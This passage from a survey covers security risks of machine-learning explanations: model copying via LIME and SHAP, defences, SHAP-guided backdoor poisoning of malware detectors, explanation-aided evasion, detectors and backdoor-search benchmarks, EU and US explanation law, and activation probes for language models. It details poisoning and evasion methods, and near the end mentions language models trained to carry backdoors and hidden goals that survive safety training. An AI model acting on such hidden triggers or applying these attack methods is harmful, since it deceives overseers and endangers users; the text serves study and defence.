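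But by default the edges are the quartiles of the data that LIME uses for comparison, and don't depend on the model. An attacker with similar data can compute them. In the twelve combinations where edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's. For two of the models trained on the crop data, one record for each of the 17 crops was enough to match the service's edges.

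Magara and colleagues then built an attack, Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. It computes its own edges, generates more varied queries, and searches for the boundary between pairs of records that get different answers. All the attacks in the table have the same query limit.

| Attack | Average fidelity | Crops, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| Service's ranking, no edges | 69.6% | 39.5% |
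| Autolycus, with the service's ranking and edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| Cutpurse | 80.1% | 91.6% |

The measure of added leakage depends heavily on the attacker used in its second term. The explanations add 7.5 points compared with an attacker who changes random features and has no edges, but nothing compared with one who computes his own edges. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to publish explanations, because a real attacker would use the best method available. The weak comparison in Aïvodji and colleagues' experiment has the same problem.

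There were exceptions. SHAP's rankings improved fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classified mushrooms, but reduced it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression on the same data. When the attacker had records of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 handwritten digits, the service's edges did about 5 points better than his own. Cutpurse did slightly worse than Autolycus on the two datasets without numerical features.

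Magara and colleagues stress that their study's scope is narrow. It covers LIME and SHAP with default settings, on tabular data, for an attacker who sees the model's probabilities, knows what type of model it is and has some similar records. It doesn't contradict the results on gradients and counterfactuals, which contain information about the model that nobody could compute from the data. It also tests the attributions only as a ranking, and their values can reveal much more. An attacker who submits an income of 3 and a debt of 2, and knows the reference applicant, can find both weights by dividing the lender's attributions of 4 and −3 by the differences from the reference, 2 and 1.

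### Defences

The attacks target different things, so a defence against one may do nothing against another. Oksuz and colleagues collected the results in the table, except for the effect of query limits on honest users, which is an obvious drawback.

| Defence | Protects | Leaves open | Cost or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | people in the training data | the person whose case the service explains, and the model | can damage predictions and explanations substantially |
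| Clipping, masking or adding noise to attributions | people in the training data | copying and reconstruction, unless somebody tests them too | 46.5% to 95% less leakage, at most 3.3% average loss of usefulness |
| Differentially private counterfactuals | the model | explanations the attacker computes himself | copying falls towards its level without counterfactuals, with some usefulness kept |
| Limits on queries | the model, against attacks that need many queries | attacks with few queries or many accounts | honest users can ask less |
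| Restricted access to stored reports | the person whose case the service explains | reports she shares herself | ordinary security work |

Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of every possible model by at most a fixed factor, usually with a tiny allowance for exceptions. If the factor is 1.1, an attacker who sees the model can learn very little about whether a given person's record was in the data. Any explanation computed from that model alone has the same guarantee. But LIME and SHAP often use additional records for comparison, and those records need separate protection.

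Differential privacy does not protect the rejected applicant whose letter went astray, because her application was never training data. It also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model. And it may hurt the people who receive the explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that it can shift the decision boundary and make the advice in a counterfactual harder to follow.

The figures for clipping, masking and noise come from DeepLeak, a study by Benhmida and colleagues of 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. They are the most encouraging in the table, but they cover only membership inference. A similar defence failed against copying. Yan and colleagues slightly altered the explanations a service returned, and the accuracy of the copies changed by less than one point. If a service draws new noise for each answer, an attacker can also remove most of it by repeating a query, because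 averaging 100 answers cuts the noise to a tenth.

Protecting a model's predictions doesn't protect its explanations. Liu and colleagues' attack still achieved an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, a tool that disguises a model's confidence to prevent membership inference.

Query limits have become much less effective as attacks have come to need fewer queries. XposedMIA needs only one query per person once the attacker has set a threshold, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also stop every customer from asking about their own case. Reports can be protected against theft with the usual measures, such as encryption, short retention and restrictions on which staff can open them.

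A company can also decide who gets which explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues, like Biecek and Samek, separate explanations for debugging from explanations for the people affected. Engineers can use gradients and influence functions without publishing them, so most of these attacks are no reason to give up debugging. Explanations for customers do have to leave the company, and it may not be free to withhold them unless the courts accept that its model is a trade secret. It can still make them less detailed. The lender could tell the applicant only that her debt was too high for her income. An attacker would learn little from that, but the applicant would no longer know how much she has to repay to qualify.

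## Explanations as a guide for attackers and a detector for defenders, from 2020

An explanation that shows an analyst which features led to a decision also shows an attacker which features to change. Nadeem and colleagues observe that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions. Defenders have tried to use explanations to detect attacks, on the theory that a manipulated input gets an unusual explanation. In both cases, the explanation is useful only if it adds information to the outputs, gradients or internal activations that the attacker or defender may already have.

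### Poisoning a malware detector

Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of programs to train a malware detector, and they get many of them from platforms where anyone can submit a file. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied how an attacker could exploit such a platform. The attacker can't choose the labels, because a pool of antivirus engines assigns them, so he submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values. The engines correctly label these programs harmless, and a detector trained on them may learn to associate the combination with harmless software. If it does, the attacker can use the combination as a trigger, adding it to his malware so that the detector classifies the malware as harmless.

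The detectors in the study used 2,351 features of Windows programs, and a practical trigger contains only a few of them. By adding up SHAP values over many programs, an attacker can see which features influence the detector most and which values of those features push it towards classifying a program as harmless.

The training set had 600,000 programs, half of them malicious. One detector was a LightGBM model, which combines 100 small decision trees. Severi and colleagues put a trigger of eight features into 6,000 harmless programs, 1% of the training data. When they added the same trigger to malware that the original detector had caught, the poisoned detector caught only 2.8% of it. With a quarter as many poisoned programs, the detector caught about 31%. Accuracy on ordinary programs and the rate of false alarms hardly changed. A neural network was harder to poison, but with a trigger of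 32 features the best strategy still reduced detection to about 5%.

These results are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless software. A real program has to keep working after it is edited, and the researchers' editing tool could reliably change only 17 of the features. An attacker who was limited to those 17 features and had to compute SHAP values by querying the model reduced LightGBM's detection to about 45%, and one who computed them on a different model reduced it to about 55%. When this second attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a stealthier strategy, detection fell by about 11 points with 1% of the data poisoned and about 40 points with 4%.

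Adding the trigger also broke some of the malware. Of 100 malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously in a test environment before the change and 47 or 44 afterwards, depending on the trigger. This is a small obstacle, since an attacker can discard the programs that no longer work.

Severi and colleagues did not compare their triggers with ones built from random features or a simpler measure of importance, so their study doesn't show how much SHAP contributed. Their appendix contains a partial test. All the strategies used SHAP to choose the features, but one chose the values by how rarely they occurred in the data. With 1% of the data poisoned and eight features, LightGBM caught 2.8% of the malware when the attacker used SHAP to choose the values and 14.9% when the attacker chose them by rarity. But the neural network with 32 features caught 20.4% when the values were chosen with SHAP and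 12.1% when they were chosen by rarity.

Knowing the important features helped the defender too. A standard anomaly detector using all the features found only about 1% of the poisoned programs. When the researchers restricted it to the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 for two of the three strategies. Removing the flagged programs and retraining brought detection back above 99%, but between 11,000 and 15,000 of the removed programs were harmless.

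The third strategy imitates combinations already common in harmless software, and the same filter caught at most 204 of its 6,000 programs. But the attacker in that experiment could change only the 17 features, and the poisoned detectors still caught 83% to 85% of the malware that carried the stealthy trigger. With so few features, the attacker had to choose between an attack that worked well and one that stayed hidden.

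### Evasion with and without an explanation

*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) compared existing evasion attacks on malware classifiers with versions that used explanations to choose which features to change. With explanations, the classifiers' accuracy on the altered malware fell by a further 13.4% on average, and on one dataset it fell to zero for four of the five models. The explanations kept the attacks from needlessly changing features that already counted towards "harmless".

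An attacker who sees only an image classifier's outputs needs many queries, because he has to estimate the gradient by making small random changes to the image and observing the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so each change reveals very little about the best direction. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, measured how much an explanation shortens this search.

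Their analysis shows that it depends on how closely the explanation points in the direction of the gradient. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the loan example, the gradient is (2, −3) and Integrated Gradients gives (4, −3), so the cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{2 \times 4 + (-3) \times (-3)}{\sqrt{13} \times 5} \approx 0.94$$

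If the lender shows only absolute values, the explanation becomes (4, 3) and the cosine is about −0.06. The systematic error from following the explanation is proportional to 1 − cos²θ, which is 0.11 with the signs and almost 1 without them. Dropping the minus signs, as many saliency maps do to look cleaner, removes most of the information the attacker wanted.

Quan and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 photographs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the service returned only its top label, with or without an explanation. For signed explanations, it gives the results of the most direct attack. For comparison, it includes an older attack that works without explanations and gets its gradients from five surrogate models.

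| What the attacker has besides the label | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Five surrogate models | 1.7% | 39.0% |
| Gradient | 61.0% | 100% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.8% | 76.3% |
| Gradient, absolute values | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| SmoothGrad, absolute values | 1.7% | 32.2% |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 1.7% | 32.2% |

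Signed explanations close to the gradient cut the number of queries about tenfold. Explanations with absolute values halved it in this setting and cut it three- to fivefold when the service also returned probabilities. The surrogate models are a fairer comparison than no help, and they did better than SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients with absolute values.

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation made the attack less effective when the attacker followed them directly. This is unsurprising for guided backpropagation, given its results in the scrambling test. However, both methods reduced the number of queries the attacker needed when he used them to train a copy of the model and the service returned probabilities. So explanations help an attacker who can only send queries, but mainly by giving him the gradient. They should help much less if the attacker already has the gradient.

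Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, claim that SHAP helps even an attacker who has the whole model. They compared a gradient attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the model's error, with one that changes pixels in proportion to their SHAP values.

| Pictures | Parameters in the network | Misclassified, gradient attack | Misclassified, SHAP attack |
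|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | about 76,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Human faces | about 76,000 | 69% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 450,000 | 34% | 60% |
| Cats and dogs | over 66 million | 98% | 89% |

SHAP did better than the gradient attack on three of the four datasets but worse on the only large network. Mollard and colleagues say the gradient attack failed because a model's loss becomes nearly flat when the model is very confident, which makes the gradient uninformative. SHAP values avoid this problem because they describe the model's output, not its loss.

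The comparison is weak evidence for SHAP, though. The researchers set the strength of the two attacks by eye to make the changes look about equally faint, and a different setting could change the ranking. The gradient attack was also simple, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. On the animal faces it could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the full range, more than six times the limit in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. It still failed on almost half the pictures, which suggests something was wrong with the attack. Stronger gradient attacks have existed for years, some with loss functions designed for the purpose, but the researchers did not test SHAP against them.

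### Detecting manipulated inputs

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) used SHAP to detect evasion attacks. They reasoned that an image classifier relies both on robust features, such as a car's wheels, which an attacker can't alter without visibly changing the picture, and on fragile patterns that people don't notice. An attack that makes the classifier label a car as a cat changes mainly the fragile patterns, so the explanation for that label should differ from the explanation for a real cat.

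The detector works as follows:

1. Collect normal pictures, and make manipulated ones with many known attacks at different settings.
2. For each picture, compute the SHAP value of every neuron in the classifier's last hidden layer for every class. The list of these values is the picture's signature.
3. Train a second network to tell normal signatures from manipulated ones.
4. Compute the signature of each new input and let the second network classify it.

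Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, each with an average activation of 1. Their weights are 2 and −1 for the "car" score, and −1 and 2 for the "cat" score. For a linear layer, a neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the amount by which its activation exceeds its average.

| Picture | Activations | SHAP values for "car" | SHAP values for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal car | 3, 1 | 4, 0 | −2, 0 |
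| Normal cat | 1, 3 | 0, −2 | 0, 4 |
| Car altered to pass as a cat | 2, 3 | 2, −2 | −1, 4 |

The altered car scores 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car", so the classifier calls it a cat. But the first neuron still contributes 2 points to "car", while for a real cat it contributes none. Fidel and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which an altered car's signature kept two of the five rows typical of cars and gained part of a pattern typical of cats.

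They tested the method on CIFAR-10, where a signature has 640 values, and on MNIST, where it has 1,280. The AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. They then left one type of attack at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on that type. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973, so the detector had learned something more general than the features of particular attacks.

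It is less clear that the detector's success comes from SHAP. SHAP computes all 640 values for a CIFAR-10 picture from 64 activations, so the signature can't contain information that the activations lack, though it may present that information in a form that is easier to learn from. Fidel and colleagues mention an earlier detector that used internal activations directly and did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, but it had a different design. They did not train their own detector on the 64 activations for comparison.

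False alarms would also burden a busy service. The researchers report high detection rates for most attacks, but at those rates the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal pictures.

A backdoor trigger is sometimes easier to look for, because it may occupy a single place in the picture. The defences SentiNet and Februus use saliency maps to locate it. If a map marks a small patch as the reason for a decision, the defender can cover the patch and see whether the decision changes, or paste it onto unrelated pictures and see whether the model now assigns them all to the same class. An ordinary feature, such as a cat's ear, should rarely make the model classify a truck as a cat, but a trigger is meant to work on any picture. This approach needs a picture that contains the trigger, so it can catch an attack in progress but can't show that a model is clean before anyone uses it. It also fails if the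 map doesn't mark the trigger, and Noppel lists removing the patch from the map as one aim of explanation-aware attackers.

Attackers who know about such detectors have defeated them before. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. A detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about it. Fidel and colleagues left testing against informed attackers to future work. They note that such an attack isn't trivial, because the calculation of SHAP values is not differentiable, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient through it. That probably makes an attack slower, but it may not prevent one.

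In a useful evaluation, the attacker would know how the detector works and try to fool the classifier and the detector together. The evaluators would then report how many more queries he needed, or how much more he had to change the picture, because of the detector. A detector that doubles either one may be worth having even if he eventually gets past it.

### Searching for a backdoor without an example

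An engineer who receives a model from somebody else usually has no picture with the trigger in it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark for this situation. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. There were four backdoors of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the backdoors worked |
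|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | a smiley face makes anything a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | the texture of elephant skin makes anything "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the photograph | a fork makes anything a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

For each pasted picture or style, the researchers altered only about one training photograph in 3,000. The classifier's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 points. Because the researchers were testing tools meant for human use, they made all the triggers easy for people to recognise, although an attacker would normally prefer a trigger that nobody notices.

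They first gave saliency maps an advantage by using photographs that contained the pasted triggers. They ran 16 attribution methods on two networks and measured how well each map matched the trigger's true position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. This is a bad sign for any defence that relies on a map to locate a trigger, although some methods may do better than others, and a defence can check a suspicious patch in other ways.

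The main test covered feature synthesis tools, which don't need photographs containing the trigger. These tools start from noise or an image generator and adjust a picture until the model strongly predicts a chosen class. If the model has learned to associate forks with the class "cicada", something like a fork may appear in the pictures made for "cicada". Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. Each tool made 100 pictures per backdoor, and the researchers kept the best 10.

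A thousand people then tried to identify the triggers. Nine groups of 100 people saw the pictures from one tool each, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. Everyone chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The group that saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools helped much with the style triggers. TABOR, which security researchers had developed to reconstruct triggers, was among the worst. It had worked on triggers of a few pixels, but the triggers in this test were larger and more complex.

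The task was also easier than a real search, because the participants had only eight options to choose from and the tools were given the class the backdoor led to. An engineer with a suspicious model would have neither advantage, and might have to examine the pictures for all 1,000 classes without knowing whether there was a backdoor at all. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted backdoors very strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. However, the participants were members of the public, and an expert might do better by rerunning a tool or testing a guess on the model. The researchers doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. They have also used the benchmark as the basis for a public competition.

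For this kind of debugging, the best existing tool came from research on attacking models rather than explaining them. It was designed to make patches that fool a classifier and look like something a person can name. Both of Casper and colleagues' tools build on it. One replaces the artificial patches with the most similar natural images, which are easier to describe and could appear among a model's inputs in use.

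## Legal duties to explain and their conflict with secrecy, 2018 to 2026

Engineers who search a model for backdoors can keep the results inside the company, but European Union law entitles customers turned down by a lender's model to some account of how the model reached its decision. Bhatt and colleagues had found that organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected, so a legal duty could change practice considerably.

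### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since May 2018. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Articles 13 and 14.** An organisation that obtains someone's personal data must tell her if it makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
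- **Article 15.** She can ask for the same information later, along with a copy of her data.
- **Article 22.** She has a right not to be subject to a decision that comes solely from automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. With a contract or consent, she can still demand that a person step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.

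None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, part of the preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision" among the safeguards people should have. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a right by itself.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. Sandra Wachter and colleagues replied that the right does not exist, because lawmakers had put the explanation in the recital and left it out of Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so it too might promise only a general description of the system. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on how cloud systems conflict with the law, lists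 three further limits that Wachter's group saw: people would have to show significant consequences, could ask only after a decision, and would have to opt out explicitly.

In the loan example, the lender could satisfy the narrow reading by telling every applicant that it scores income and debt and approves high scores. Under the broad reading, it would also have to tell the rejected applicant why her own score of 1 was too low.

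Other lawyers doubted that explanations were what people needed. Edwards and Veale (2018) ask in the subtitle of *Enslaving the Algorithm* whether a "right to better decisions" should replace a right to an explanation. In an earlier article, they called the right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for".

### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell then suggested in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that organisations avoid the dispute by giving people counterfactual explanations whether or not the law requires them. They still held that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and they added that the inner workings of a complex model are hard to explain to anyone. But they thought people mainly want an explanation to help them understand why they got a decision, give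 them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change to get a different one, none of which requires knowing the model's internal logic.

For the rejected applicant, the counterfactual is that an income of 3.5 would have got her the loan. She can use this to decide what to change, as long as the lender keeps the same model. It also helps her contest the decision if the lender has her data wrong. If she actually earns 3.6, she can see that the lender rejected her because of the mistake.

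Such a statement is much less help if the rule is unfair. Suppose the lender approves most people at a score of 2 but requires a score of 3 from people in one district. An applicant there with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 would learn that she needs an income of 4, since 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. The statement is true, but she could not tell from it that someone outside the district with the same debt needs an income of only 3.5. To find that out, she would have to compare letters with that person, or the lender would have to vary the district too.

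The proposal also protects the lender's secrets less than its title suggests. One counterfactual reveals little about a complicated model, but the extraction experiments showed that about a thousand can be enough to copy such a model.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had.

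The company had given her little useful information. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information indicated that she had very good credit, although the actual assessment was that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK challenged that decision. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her, and the expert's minimum was:

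- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Disclosing the formula would have given a rival the model itself, with no need to query it. The list would also have contained other people's results.

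The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required so much. The Court answered that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result, mainly because a person who doesn't know why she was refused can't properly use her right to contest the refusal.

But the Court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complex to explain. For a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed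 something close to this, but the Court did not require it.

The word "actually" makes the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter. In CK's case, the company's account was short and easy to understand, but it contradicted the decision, and the Court ruled that the company must explain how it had arrived at the actual result. A post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would presumably fail for the same reason. The Court did not say how to measure faithfulness, and the experiments on saliency maps and attributions suggest that this will be difficult.

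The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The authority or court also may not leave the person with no information at all.

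The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the Court does not decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to determine what CK would receive.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes its own right to explanation. *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions an organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. The uses listed there include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. Someone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

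The European Commission had not included this right in its original proposal. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked in a commentary what the right would add if the GDPR already gave people a right to an explanation. The question has been more pressing since 2025, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and the GDPR now provides it for a fully automated refusal of credit. Article 86 should matter more when a loan officer reads the model's score and makes the decision herself, since that decision may not be "solely" automated. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, takes credit for getting Article 86 into the Act in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanations to be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

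Two other articles of the AI Act apply to companies that build high-risk systems. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, explains that Article 13 requires instructions for use and enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output, and that explainability techniques can help with both. According to the Commission's summary of *Article 15* on the AI Act Service Desk, developers must take measures against attacks such as data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality.

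An explanation that a developer provides under Article 13 could therefore make an attack covered by Article 15 easier. Neither article resolves this conflict, though the Article 13 explanations go to a business customer, who can sign a confidentiality agreement. The technical standards that would fill in the details are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing both duties.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made that change in July 2026. The dates are now:

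| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations to affected people (Article 86) | the organisation using the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency and security (Articles 13 and 15), for uses listed in Annex III | mainly the developer | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for AI in products that Annex I covers | mainly the developer | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 kept its date because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In practice, it may apply to very little yet. One of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The Act also exempts organisations whose high-risk systems were on the market before Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers new copies of an old system, as long as the design stays the same.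 Read literally, the Act could let a lender buy a scoring system today and use it for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

A court might reject that reading, since Article 86 protects individuals and does not regulate how a system is designed. Until a court rules, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

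The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. An explanation for a regulator can be far more detailed than one for a customer, and it need not become public.

### American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given applicants turned down by American lenders the right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. One reason listed in the sample notice in Regulation B, which implements the Act, is "excessive obligations in relation to income". The lender must give its principal reasons but need not describe how each one counted against the applicant.

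A reason this general is fairly safe to disclose, but it doesn't tell the loan applicant what they would need to achieve to get the loan. The American duty covers decisions that the GDPR may not cover, such as the loan officer's, but it can require less detail about each.

### Do the required explanations carry the risk?

The lender could explain its decision in several ways. The middle column of the table compares each with the 2025 judgment. Where the Court did not discuss a form of explanation, the entry is an inference from the Court's reasoning.

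| What the lender tells the applicant | Does it satisfy the GDPR? | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The formula, without comment | Not if it is complex | The whole model |
| An income of 3.5 would have been enough | Possibly | One point on the boundary between approval and rejection |
| Her attributions are 4 for income and −3 for debt | Uncertain, since they don't show what would have changed the result | Both weights, if he also knows her data and the reference applicant's |
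| The past borrowers who most influenced her score | Doubtful, and a court or authority would have to weigh their privacy first | Records from the training data |
| Her debt is too high for her income | Perhaps too vague | Almost nothing |

The law does not require disclosing the formula, which is the most dangerous disclosure because it reveals everything. The Court considers a complex formula useless to the person who asked. Counterfactual explanations have the best claim to satisfy the law, but they carry a risk that depends on how many of them an attacker can collect.

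The GDPR does not require a company to answer the bulk queries that Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker relied on. The right of access belongs to a real person and concerns a decision about her, and recital 63 provides for its use "at reasonable intervals". A lender can check who is asking before it replies. It may also choose, as a business decision, to let anyone type made-up figures into a web page and see what would have been approved.

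If a model is very simple, even a few honest letters can reveal it. Suppose a second applicant, with an income of 1 and a debt of 1, learns that an income of 2 would have been enough. If the two applicants compare letters and know that the rule is linear, they can draw the whole boundary from two points, (3.5, 2) and (2, 1). A model with hundreds of features would take far more letters, although a consumer group or a competitor might manage to collect them.

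Membership inference does not invade a person's privacy when the explanation letter reaches only her, even though XposedMIA needed just one explanation per person. She can learn from the letter only whether her own record was in the training data. The danger is that somebody else reads it, and preventing that is a matter of ordinary security.

Lenders can ask for payslips to check the income applicants report, which weakens another common objection to explanations, that applicants will use them to cheat. Keeping the criteria secret would protect a lender only against applicants who had not guessed that a higher income helps.

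This defence does not work for malware detection, where attackers can change many of the features. But the law gives these attackers no right to an explanation. When a detector blocks a file, the file's author can't demand reasons under Article 15 of the GDPR, because the detector has classified the file and made no decision about him. Most of the detectors that Warnecke, Nadeem and their colleagues studied are of this kind, so their owners can keep the explanations for their own analysts.

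The conflict is hardest to avoid in fraud detection. A bank's model may block an honest customer's payments or close her account, and she has as good a reason to want an explanation as CK had. A fraudster would use the same explanation to change his next attempt, and there may be no document like a payslip to expose him. The AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. The GDPR has no such general exception, though Article 23 lets EU and national laws restrict GDPR rights when necessary and proportionate.

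Without such a law, a bank that wants to withhold its reasons would probably have to justify this to an authority or a court. That gives the honest customer some protection, because someone with access to the model can check whether the bank's account of it is true. But the process is slow. CK's case, which began over a phone contract, had been in the courts for more than five years when the Court of Justice ruled.

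## Looking inside language models for faults and threats, from 2023

A lender can explain a refusal by listing a few facts about the applicant, because its model uses only a few. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has too many inputs for such a short list. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the tokens before it. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a feature attribution for every token of the answer contains about 625,000 scores.

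Even a short attribution can leave out a step that the answer depends on. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's model Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. An attribution might give high scores to "legs" and "webs", but it would not show the intermediate step of identifying the spider, because the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers found a pattern for "spider" in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

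Many questions about the faults and misuse of language models concern things that the text may not mention. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model picked up a hidden goal in training, and a security team may want to know whether a user is preparing an attack. Researchers have therefore turned to the model's activations. At every layer, a language model has a vector of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long.

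### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors to detect one property. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

1. Collect texts with and without the property, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and ordinary requests, and label them.
2. Run the language model on each text and record the activation vector x at one layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that give texts with the property a probability p near 1 and the others a probability near 0.
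4. For a new text, compute p and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sum inside the brackets has the same form as the lender's formula, with activations in place of income and debt. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and the constant is −1. A text with activations of 2 and 1 has a sum of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. A text with activations of 0.5 and 1 has a sum of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22.

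A probe takes very little compute to run, because the language model has already computed the activations. But it can detect only a property that somebody thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues also point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that a probe may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use. For example, a probe that detects a patient's sex in a medical model's activations wouldn't show that sex affects the diagnosis.

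Researchers have also trained probes on models with planted backdoors. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors that survived later safety training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and mentions probes that detect when such a model switches to its hidden behaviour. Like the saliency-map defences for image models, these probes can catch a backdoor only while it is in use.

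### Probes that detect misuse

By 2026, two AI companies were using probes to find dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which can double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first.

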